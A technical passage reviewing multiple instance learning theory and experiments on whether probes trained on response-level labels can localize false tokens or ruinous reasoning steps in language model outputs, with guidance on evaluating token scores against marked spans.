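Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved an early positive result for bags whose instances are drawn independently from one distribution. They reduced learning from such bags to learning from single instances with one-sided label noise. The reduction takes one token from each response and gives it the response's label. An offending token always gets a positive label. If each token is offending with probability θ, an ordinary token in a response of r tokens gets a negative label only when the other r − 1 tokens are also ordinary, which has probability (1 − θ)^(r − 1).

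For a 300-token response, that probability is 0.74 if one token in 1,000 is offending and 0.05 if one in 100 is. It is the same for every ordinary token, so the noise is random, and only positive labels can be wrong. Any type of classifier that can be learned despite such noise can therefore be learned from bags. For classifiers that accept a box-shaped region, Blum and Kalai also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly r.

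The tokens of a response badly violate the independence assumption. After "It opened in", the next token is probably a year, and biographies and recipes use different words. The assumption also rules out the "according to" problem, because it doesn't allow a phrase to accompany errors more often than it would by chance.

Doran and Ray replace independence with a much weaker condition that lets each bag have its own distribution over instances. Offending instances must never appear in negative bags, and there must be some γ > 0 such that every ordinary instance has a probability of at least γ of coming from a negative bag. That probability is zero for forks, and for "according to" in the first training set.

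Let c(x) be the probability that an instance x came from a positive bag. It is 1 for every offending instance and at most 1 − γ for every ordinary one. A probe trained on copied labels estimates c(x), so an ideal probe ranks all offending instances above all ordinary ones. If 5% of the occurrences of "according to" are in true responses, the phrase has an ideal score of 0.95 and a wrong year has 1. A threshold of 0.975 would separate them, but choosing it requires knowing γ. Doran and Ray therefore guarantee good rankings from ordinary supervised training, but for accurate yes-or-no labels they need a different procedure that never contradicts a negative label and contradicts as few positive labels as possible.

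Ignoring other factors, the number of examples that guarantees a good ranking grows as 1/(γp)⁴, where p is the share of the rarer kind of instance. Halving γ multiplies that number by about 16. If one token in 600 is offending, the p term alone is a factor of about 10¹¹. The bound therefore offers little reassurance when errors are rare, although it describes the worst case and real probes may need far fewer examples.

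Doran and Ray compared a support vector machine trained on copied labels with four designed for bags, using 45 datasets of images, newsgroup posts and birdsong that had instance labels for testing. The copied-label method had the best average rank by instance AUROC, but it did badly on one newsgroup dataset, with an AUROC of 0.454 compared with 0.938 for MI-SVM.

Doran and Ray's theorems do allow dependent instances. They use only one instance from each bag, so the other instances can depend on it in any way, and a hidden state can carry information about order. The condition on γ is difficult to meet with hidden states. If graders reject every response that contains "in 1936", a full stop that follows this phrase never occurs in a true response. Under content labels, that full stop is an ordinary token with a γ of zero.

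Known hardness results for multiple instance learning also rely on negative instances that never appear in negative bags. In one construction that Doran and Ray analyze, each instance pairs an assignment of values to logical variables with one clause of a formula, and is positive if the assignment satisfies the clause. Each bag contains one assignment paired with every clause. If the assignment satisfies the first clause but not the second, the second instance is negative, but it always appears with the positive first instance and so never in a negative bag. Similarly, a hidden state that encodes all the text so far always appears with the same earlier tokens.

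The condition is easier to meet with evidence labels, which mark the full stop as positive because its hidden state shows that the response is false. Response labels are therefore better for finding the hidden states that reveal an error than for finding the erroneous words.

### Which token scores can be trusted

*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) examines which deep learning methods can learn instance labels, assuming that they already learn bag labels. The central condition is that an instance's score must come from its own features. By Jang and Kwon's analysis, methods that pool features fail this condition, and so do methods that multiply features by attention weights before classifying them, because the weights depend on the whole bag. *Conjunctive pooling* satisfies the condition because it scores each instance first and then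 multiplies the scores by the weights. Of the five pooling types they studied, it is the only one they found able to learn instance labels when the instances in a bag depend on each other.

Their test on synthetic data fits this analysis:

| Method | Attention weights multiply | Bag AUROC | Instance AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | Features | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | Features | 0.962 | 0.537 |
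| Additive MIL | Features | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Scores | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best of the four at detection and close to chance at localization.

Conjunctive pooling alone can't guarantee localization, though. In the first training set above, a conjunctive probe can give "according to" a high score based on that phrase's hidden states, attend to it, and classify every response correctly. Jang and Kwon derive instance learning from the premise that the lowest achievable bag error is a weighted sum of the lowest achievable instance errors. Their formal setup also pairs each training instance with its bag's label, so a method can have low instance error without finding the offending instances. Their condition is best treated as necessary but not sufficient.

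*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which classifies tissue slides, gives the slide's label to the 5% to 20% of image patches with the most attention, then trains the attention network to classify those patches. The paper uses Jang and Kwon's condition to prove that the network can learn instance labels. But the network scores each patch from its own features regardless of which patches were selected, so the condition holds even if the selection was wrong.

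For a linear probe, weighting the features gives the same response logit as weighting the scores, so the condition matters only for choosing which number to show as a token's score. It supports showing w·hᵢ rather than the contribution aᵢ(w·hᵢ). However, attention can give little weight to tokens with high w·hᵢ in true responses, so training may leave false alarms in these scores.

Jang and Kwon also argue that a method can't learn instance labels if it extracts features with a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier instances into later ones. On synthetic web-traffic data, they measured how well methods ranked individual time points, where 1 is perfect. Conjunctive pooling scored 0.676 without recurrent features, 0.523 when it used them for the instance scores, and 0.714 when it used them only for the attention weights.

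A language model's hidden states also carry information from earlier tokens. A probe often needs that information, because context can make a token wrong, as with "ammonia" after "bleach". Applying this result strictly would therefore go too far, since it would exclude every probe on hidden states. The experiment still suggests testing a design in which later layers set the attention weights and an earlier layer, with less context mixed in, supplies the token scores.

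### A test for learning from absence

Under the standard assumption, a bag can be positive only because of something it contains. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt) uses artificial data to test whether models follow this assumption. Each negative training bag contains ordinary instances and one "poison" instance that is very easy to recognize. Each positive training bag contains ordinary instances and one to four positive ones, which are slightly harder to recognize. A model can therefore separate the training bags by detecting either positive instances or the absence of the poison. In the test data, the poison is in the positive bags instead. A model that relied on its absence ranks the test bags backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5.

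Four deep models, including the attention pooling model of Ilse and colleagues, had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. A fifth, based on Hopfield networks, is also listed as failing, but its training AUROC was 0.495, so it had hardly learned anything. CausalMIL and mi-Net, which takes the maximum of its instance scores, both reached 1.000 in testing.

A model can pass the test without following the standard assumption. A support vector machine trained on copied labels had a test AUROC of 0.998, although it ignores bags. The test also measures only bag scores, so a model can pass it and still mark the wrong instances. Following the standard assumption hurts performance when bag labels depend on a different rule. In another test, where a positive bag had to contain two kinds of instance, attention pooling reached 1.000 and mi-Net 0.000.

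A similar shortcut could arise in text if every true training response began with "As far as I know" and no false one did. An attention probe could learn to associate the phrase with truth and then classify false responses that begin with it as true. Max pooling prevents this in the artificial data, because adding an instance to a bag can never lower the maximum. It doesn't prevent the shortcut in text, because adding words at the beginning of a response changes the hidden state of every later token. A wrong year may therefore score lower after "As far as I know" than without it.

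The artificial instances are independent and have no order, so these results don't apply to token probes, even those with max pooling. But a developer can run the same kind of test on text by adding a harmless phrase to all the true training responses, putting it in the false test responses instead, and recomputing the hidden states.

### Failure points that depend on later text

Even exact token labels can't make a probe recover something that the text so far doesn't determine. Subhnil and colleagues prove this for V*_t, the highest chance of success at step t or any later step of a reasoning trace, which they use to define the step that ruined it. Their Proposition 2 covers traces that end in a wrong answer. A probe that reads only the text up to step t can recover V*_t exactly if and only if that text leaves no variance in V*_t. For any prediction f based on the text so far, the expected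 squared error is

E[(V*_t − f)²] = E[Var(V*_t | text so far)] + E[(E[V*_t | text so far] − f)²].

Better training can shrink the second term to zero but has no effect on the first.

Suppose a model makes a sign error at step t. In one attempt out of ten, it then detects a problem and recovers to a 50% chance of success, and the other nine attempts have no chance. The chance of success at the sign error is therefore 0.05. Among the traces that end in a wrong answer, 18 out of 19 never recovered, so V*_t is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, and the sign error ruined the trace. In the remaining one, V*_t is 0.5, so the sign error did not ruin it. The hidden states up to step t are the same in both cases, so the best prediction a probe can make for V*_t is 0.074, which is wrong for both.

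The proposition doesn't rule out useful estimates, and it applies only where the variance is above zero. The variance can be zero even when the outcome is uncertain. For example, if the chance of success stayed at 0.5 at every step until the final answer, V*_t would always be 0.5. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the variance, and they say the proposition does not explain how well their probes located failures.

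A finished trace removes this obstacle, because the step that ruined it comes right after the last step whose chance of success was above 0.1. But in a causal language model, later tokens don't change the hidden state at step t, so a probe that scores each token from its own hidden state gives the same scores before and after the trace is finished. To use the rest of the trace, the probe would have to read later hidden states as well.

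The proposition poses no problem for many factual errors. For example, the question and the words "It opened in 1936" are enough to determine that the year is wrong, whatever follows. But if a label marks only errors that the model never corrects, it depends on later text, so a probe on "1936" can only predict it.

### Conditions that favor localization

Developers can check most of these conditions before training a probe and the rest soon afterwards:

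- Ordinary phrases from false responses also appear in true ones. For each common phrase, count the share of its occurrences that fall in true responses. Doran and Ray's guarantees need this share to be above zero and weaken quickly as it shrinks.
- Some true responses answer the same prompts and open with the same words as false ones. As with "According to the guide", this forces low scores on the shared opening.
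- Some false responses stop right after the error. The shortened bridge answer shows how this forces a high score on the year, which a full stop could otherwise replace.
- Each kind of error is the only error in some false responses. Otherwise max pooling can reach zero loss without ever learning it, like the wrong dates in the biographies.
- Responses labeled true contain no offending text, including errors that the model corrects later. Both Blum and Kalai and Doran and Ray assume that negative labels are reliable.
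- The true responses contain many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. With fewer, a linear probe may be able to fit any pattern of token labels.
- Each token's score comes from its own hidden state, without an attention weight, as Jang and Kwon's condition requires. Check the scores in true responses too, because attention can hide high ones.
- Moving a harmless phrase from the true responses to the false ones doesn't reverse the ranking of responses. This is the text version of Raff and Holt's test.
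- An annotator who sees only the text up to a token can decide whether that token is offending. If the decision depends on what comes next, Proposition 2 applies, and the probe needs to read later tokens.

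## Tests of token scores against marked spans

A training set can meet all of these conditions and still produce a probe that gives high scores to the wrong words. To check for this directly, researchers can mark the offending spans in some responses and compare the marks with the probe's scores. They have made such comparisons for small text classifiers and medical images, but seldom for language model probes.

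### Sentence classifiers scored word by word

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, trained networks on sentence labels and tested whether the attention weights identified the words responsible for each label. The four tasks were to find words that express uncertainty, such as "may"; grammatical errors in essays by learners of English; positive phrases in tweets; and negative phrases in tweets. Annotators had marked the words in all these datasets, but the networks were not trained on these marks.

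The network gives each word a value ãᵢ between 0 and 1 and divides it by the sum over the sentence to get the attention weight. The undivided value serves as the word's score, with a natural cut-off at 0.5. Two small loss terms push these values towards usable labels:

(min ãᵢ)² and (max ãᵢ − Y)².

The term with the minimum is based on the assumption that every sentence has at least one unmarked word. The term with the maximum applies max pooling to the attention values. If the values ãᵢ were the token probabilities of the bridge answer, the lowest would be 0.12 and the highest 0.88, so each term would be 0.014.

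Rei and Søgaard measured how well the scores rank the words by mean average precision. For each marked word, take the share of marked words among all words ranked at least as high, then average these shares. The bridge answer would score 1 if only the year is marked, because the year ranks first, and 0.5 if the full stop outranked it. The results were:

| Task | Word counts | Attention | Trained on marked words | Share of gap closed |
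|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.818 | 0.879 | 0.965 | 41% |
| Grammatical errors | 0.378 | 0.478 | 0.591 | 47% |
| Negative phrases | 0.442 | 0.544 | 0.677 | 43% |
| Positive phrases | 0.476 | 0.565 | 0.674 | 45% |

The word-count baseline scores a word by how often it, and the short phrases around it, occur in positive sentences. This amounts to copying the sentence label to every word and averaging the labels for each word or phrase. The baseline already does well on uncertainty, since "may" signals uncertainty almost wherever it occurs, and this explains most of attention's apparent closeness to the network trained on marked words. On every task, attention closes a little under half of the gap between the counting baseline and that network.

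Scores that rank words well can still give poor yes-or-no labels. On uncertainty, the word counts ranked words well, but their F1 was 26.6% because only 16% of the words they flagged were marked. The attention values reached an F1 of 73.3%, compared with 79.1% for the network trained on marked words.

In the tweets, attention weights were also high on evidence against a label. The networks for positive and negative sentiment both gave "disappointing" a high weight. This helps classify a tweet as not positive, but it is a mistake if the weight is supposed to mark positive phrases.

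### What sharper attention changed

*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) applied the same method to RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and it nearly failed. On the uncertainty task, it ranked words only slightly better than random scores, while still classifying sentences well. In one example sentence, every word had a score of 0.99. Equal scores, whatever their value, turn attention into mean pooling, which was evidently good enough to predict the sentence label.

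Bujel and colleagues blame the transformer's own attention layers, which spread information about the sentence across many tokens before the final attention step. Their remedy was to raise the values to a power β before dividing:

aᵢ = ãᵢ^β / (ã₁^β + … + ã_T^β).

With β = 2, the weight of "1936" in the bridge answer rises from 0.35 to 0.47 and that of "opened" falls from 0.11 to 0.04. The effect on the trained networks was much larger:

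| Dataset | Random ranking | β = 1 | β = 2 | Sentence F1, β = 1 | Sentence F1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.912 | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| Learner essays (FCE) | 0.340 | 0.489 | 0.539 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Essays, mixed levels (BEA) | 0.270 | 0.358 | 0.411 | 83.4% | 83.7% |

The word scores are the values before squaring, and squaring wouldn't change their order anyway. So the improvement must come from training the network to build its sentence vector from sharper weights. In the example sentence, "may" and "seems" kept scores of 0.99 and "not" scored 0.94, while no other word scored above 0.15.

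A probe might not benefit as much from sharper attention. Bujel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, so training could move information towards the uncertain words. Training a probe doesn't change the hidden states, so sharper attention might concentrate on the full stop after an error.

Bujel and colleagues also used some word labels to choose β, although their method trains without them. They tried values from 1 to 4 on development data and picked 2 because it improved the labeling of words. Sentence labels alone would have given them little reason to prefer 2, since sentence F1 rose by at most 0.9 points.

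### Tissue slides and the same method at chance

Medical imaging provides a similar test, with tissue slides as the bags and image patches as the instances. Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *SGPMIL*, compared the attention scores of eight methods with annotations of the diseased areas. Their own method, SGPMIL, learns a probability distribution over each patch's attention score instead of a single value. The AUROCs over patches for five of the methods were:

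| Method | CAMELYON16 | BRACS |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention of Ilse and colleagues | 0.910 | 0.560 |
| CLAM | 0.792 | 0.590 |
| MixMIL | 0.670 | 0.528 |
| TransMIL | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| SGPMIL | 0.979 | 0.899 |

The task in CAMELYON16 is to detect whether breast cancer has spread, and the task in BRACS is to classify breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Lolos and colleagues describe gated attention, CLAM and MixMIL as performing at chance on BRACS. Gated attention had localized well on CAMELYON16, so success on one task is weak evidence that a method will succeed on another. The extra class in BRACS may be part of the reason, because a single attention weight can mark evidence for any of the three diagnoses.

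On CAMELYON16, SGPMIL's patch scores were clearly better than those of gated attention and CLAM, but its slide-level AUROC was not significantly higher than either's.

In an ablation, Lolos and colleagues replaced the softmax in an older method with a sigmoid. Its slide AUROC rose from 0.954 to 0.970, but its patch AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.822. Anyone choosing between the two versions by slide AUROC would have picked the one that was worse at finding the tumor. Adding a learned linear term to the sigmoid version raised the patch AUROC to 0.970 and the slide AUROC by only 0.009.

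### The gap in work on hallucination probes

Most work on multiple instance methods for detecting hallucinations has not tested token scores against marked spans. Niu and colleagues illustrate how the most informative tokens can fall at different positions in an answer but report no localization score, and Fujikawa and Sato leave localization to future work. Rathi and Radford ran such a test on medical tokens, which are easier to locate than hallucinations.

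An informal experiment with a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gives some idea of how well a probe can do when trained on token labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the false tokens in about 100 of the wrong answers. If an answer gave London as the capital of France, "London" was labeled 1 and every other token 0. A logistic regression then learned to predict these labels from the hidden states after layer 12.

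On new answers, this probe mostly highlighted only the false words, though it missed some and had trouble with names split into several tokens. Probes trained on the average hidden state or on the last token gave diffuse scores that often missed the false word. A probe trained on copied labels did badly even on the labels it was trained to predict.

The evidence is thin because the highlights were compared by eye and the test answers were also used to choose the regularization strength. The probe also did not transfer reliably to statements in another format. Because it was trained on marked tokens, the result shows that a linear probe can localize simple falsehoods in this setting, but not whether a probe trained on response labels could do the same.

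### Finding the step that ruined a reasoning trace

Subhnil and colleagues ran a much larger test on reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They sampled 144,000 traces each from the reasoning models Qwen3 4B and 8B on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and used rollouts to find the step after which the model could no longer recover.

Their detector, trained by copying the final label to every step, had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as how often the trace included self-checks or backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The team had decided in advance that a gain below 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states, and the detector's gain was below that on both models.

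The detector also missed many of the traces for which localization would be most useful. On the 8B model, it rated 81% of the traces ruined by one step as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that remained recoverable to the end.

To judge localization, the team compared each probe with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. For a trace of L steps, the rule picks step

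t = round(f(L − 1)),

where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. This works because the ruinous step tends to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through the trace on the 4B model and 75% on the 8B model. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the rule picks step 15. The prediction counts as a hit if the true step is within two steps, so from 13 to 17.

The shares of hits, for probes that read only hidden states, were:

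| Probe | Label used in training | Model | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-label probe | Whether the final answer is correct | 4B | 0.304 | 0.481 |
| Value probe | Success rate of rollouts from each step | 4B | 0.364 | 0.481 |
| Value probe | Success rate of rollouts from each step | 8B | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| Pointer probe | The ruinous step itself | 4B | 0.463 | 0.469 |

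The final-label probe, which was trained on coarse labels, did worse than the length rule in every run. Its prediction is the step where its estimate of success drops most. The value probe was trained on far more detailed labels but gave no consistent improvement. On hidden states alone, its advantage over the final-label probe was clearly above zero in only one of five runs.

The pointer probe had the most favorable conditions. It learned from 8,971 traces with a known ruinous step, and its input was the whole finished trace, so it could use what happened after the failure. It still did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 test traces.

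The average of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one weighting of an auxiliary loss. Under another weighting, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about the ruinous step beyond what the length of the trace provides, but these probes could extract little of it.

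Position can also make a probe's scores look more informative than they are. On the 8B model, the detector's predicted chance of success was 0.035 lower at the ruinous step than at the other steps of the same trace. When the team compared the ruinous step only with steps at similar positions, the difference shrank to 0.005. On the 4B model, it shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

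Two problems with the data make the negative result less conclusive. Because of a padding error, the team read each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The team did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

The labels are noisy too. They come from 4 to 16 rollouts at roughly every second step, and two separate collections of rollouts gave different failure types for 84 of the 815 traces they shared. Nobody knows what hit rate a perfect probe could reach against such labels. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise matters more than the padding error, and they take the small gain from averaging as a sign that the probes pick up something.

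The experiment doesn't show whether final labels caused the poor localization, because the probe trained on the ruinous step also failed to beat the rule. The final-label probe scored 18 points below the rule and the other probe less than one point below, but the two had different designs and test traces. Even a hit is much less precise than a highlighted word, since the five steps that count as hits usually span at least 2,000 tokens.

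### Nearly the same AUROC, very different alarms

De Negri and colleagues show that a response-level AUROC reveals little about the placement of token scores. They trained probes to warn of repetition loops in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, using 26 combinations of training tokens and targets. All the probes were trained on marked onsets, so the comparison tests the metric and not training from response labels.

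The probes' AUROC ranged only from 0.9975 to 0.9998. With thresholds set to allow alarms on 5% of healthy validation responses, the probes flagged 4% to 21% of the 256 tokens before a loop and 53% to 93% of the tokens in and after the loop. A version that also trained small adapters inside the language model flagged 58% of the tokens before a loop, with an AUROC of 0.9982.

The team then shuffled the token scores at random within each response. Each response's highest score stayed the same, and so did the AUROC. At a stricter threshold, the share of pre-loop tokens flagged by one probe rose from 3% to 63%, because the shuffle moved high scores from inside the loop to before it. When the team kept only the highest score in each response, the share fell to zero and the AUROC was again unchanged.

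Shuffling the token scores within a response would also leave its mean, top-k or softmax score unchanged, because none of them depends on token order. Testing these response scores therefore cannot show whether the high token scores are on the right tokens.

Selecting a probe by AUROC is unreliable. The probes' ranking by validation AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with their ranking by flagged pre-loop tokens on the test set. Ranking them by flagged pre-loop tokens in validation instead gave a correlation of 0.94. AUROC also distinguished poorly between layers. It stayed above 0.96 at every layer, while the best layer flagged seven times as many pre-loop tokens as the worst.

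A probe can flag more of the right tokens just by flagging more tokens overall, so a test also has to check the other tokens. At layer 15, adapters raised the flagged share of the 256 tokens before a loop from 19% to 52%, but they also raised the flagged share of earlier tokens from 6% to 35%. The ratio between the two shares therefore fell from about 3 to about 1.5.

### Marking the spans

In a sound test, annotators mark spans without seeing the probe's scores. They need to know whether to mark content, onset or evidence. If they mark content, researchers can also report how often the highest score falls on the token just after the span, to distinguish probes that find the wrong passage from probes that find the evidence one token late.

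Using a language model to mark the spans can distort test results. De Negri and colleagues used a judge that marked the start of the loop 380 to 1,250 tokens too late in ten Apertus responses. An alarm in the middle of a loop could therefore count as an early warning, which raised measured coverage by up to 5 percentage points on familiar types of prompt and up to 12 on new ones.

The human check in that study was also limited, because the reviewers saw the judge's answer before giving their own and only one person read each response. If two people independently marked a sample of responses, their agreement would show how closely a probe could reasonably match human marks.

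The marks also should not come from the method under test. Subhnil and colleagues found that a search using rollouts came within two steps of the step that caused the failure in 80.4% of cases. They report this figure separately from the probes' results because the search used the same rollouts that defined the correct answer.

### Comparing tokens within a response

Tests should score localization separately within each positive response and then average the results. If a test pools the tokens of all responses, a probe can score well through detection alone. For example, a probe that gives 1 to every token in a false response and 0 to every token in a true response can do well on the pooled test, even though its outputs don't show where any error is.

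Let each response have 300 tokens and each false response one wrong token. If half of the responses are false, the pooled AUROC is

(300 + 299/2)/599 = 0.75.

A probe could give every token in a response the same score and still score false responses higher than true ones. If each response has 300 tokens and each false response has one wrong token, that token outranks all 300 tokens of any true response and ties with the other 299 in its own. When one response in ten is false, the AUROC pooled over all responses is 0.95. The AUROC within false responses is 0.5 whatever the share of false responses, which correctly reflects that the probe does not locate the wrong token.

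The within-response figure needs its own error bars. Tokens from one response depend on each other, so resampling individual tokens would understate the uncertainty. Subhnil and colleagues resample whole problems and compare each probe with the length rule on the same traces. Several training runs are also necessary, because probes trained with max pooling or similar losses can give high scores to different tokens depending on their starting weights.

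### Baselines from position and token identity

A position baseline learns where errors usually occur, using marked responses outside the test set, and then scores each token by its place in the response. The pointer probe's hit rate of 46% would look like a success without this baseline for comparison.

A token-identity baseline scores each token by its identity alone. One version is Rei and Søgaard's word counts. Another is a linear classifier trained on the language model's input embeddings, which represent each token before any layer adds information from the surrounding text.

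Token identity can produce a very high AUROC when errors have a typical form. Suppose that a 300-token biography contains five years, one of them wrong, and that a scorer gives all five the same high score and everything else a low one. The wrong year outranks 295 tokens and ties with four, so the AUROC is

(295 + 4/2)/299 = 0.993.

A scorer that has only learned to recognize years can't show a reader which year is wrong. If a response contains five years, one of them wrong, and the scorer gives all five the same score, the AUROC among those years is 0.5. Whenever errors concentrate in names, dates or numbers, a test should therefore also compare each wrong item with correct items of the same kind in the same response.

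A probe trained on response labels copied to every token is a useful third baseline. It uses the same hidden states as the more elaborate methods, so any advantage they have over it must come from the pooling rule or the pseudo-labels.

### A ceiling from marked spans

The ceiling is a probe of the same form, reading the same layer, trained on marked spans from separate responses. Together with the best simple baseline, it puts the result on a scale:

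share of gap closed = (score of tested probe − baseline)/(ceiling − baseline).

The shares given for Rei and Søgaard's attention scores come from this formula.

The scale can't be used when the ceiling is no higher than the baseline, as with the pointer probe. The test then can't show whether response labels were too coarse, because the hidden states may lack the information, the marks may be too noisy, or the probe may be the wrong kind.

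A probe trained on only a small set of marked spans can set too low a ceiling for probes trained on response labels. A probe trained on tens of thousands of response labels might score higher than one trained on a few hundred marked responses because its training text was more varied. Retraining the span-trained probe on increasing numbers of marked responses shows whether its score has leveled off.

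### Precision when offending tokens are rare

AUROC can stay high even when most highlighted tokens are false alarms. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) tested this in *Reverse Probing*, using hospital discharge summaries in which medical experts had marked statements that the patient's record did not support. They fed each summary to a language model with and without the record, extracted hundreds of features from the model's activations and output probabilities, and trained classifiers on the marked tokens.

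With the same language model, OpenBioLLM-8B, and the same type of classifier, the results were:

| Summaries written by | Share of tokens unsupported | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.33% | 0.883 | 0.498 |
| A language model | 2.05% | 0.936 | 0.289 |

The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. For random scores, this area is about equal to the share of tokens that are positive, so 0.289 is roughly 14 times the chance level. The summaries with the higher AUROC had the lower precision because their unsupported tokens were much rarer.

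The effect is stronger for a single wrong date in a 300-token biography. Its rank among the tokens determines both measures:

| Rank of the wrong date | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 31 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

With an AUROC of 0.95, a reader following the scores from the top would check 15 correct tokens before reaching the wrong one.

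Precision at the threshold used in practice has to be measured on true responses as well as false ones, because every flag in a true response is a false alarm. If one in ten 300-token responses contains a single wrong token, ten responses contain one wrong token and 2,999 others. A probe that flags 80% of wrong tokens and only 0.1% of other tokens would raise 0.8 correct flags and 3.0 false ones on average, for a precision of 21%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false responses, the same probe would have a precision of 57%.

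The threshold should be chosen on separate data. Lolos and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each method and reported the best accuracy, which overstates the accuracy a user would get with a threshold fixed beforehand. Any marked spans used to choose a threshold, a layer or a setting such as β should also count toward the token labels a method needs.

The test responses should include kinds of errors and prompts that were not in the training data. If a developer wants to use a probe trained on short answers about bridges to check medical reports, annotators should mark the errors in some of those reports.
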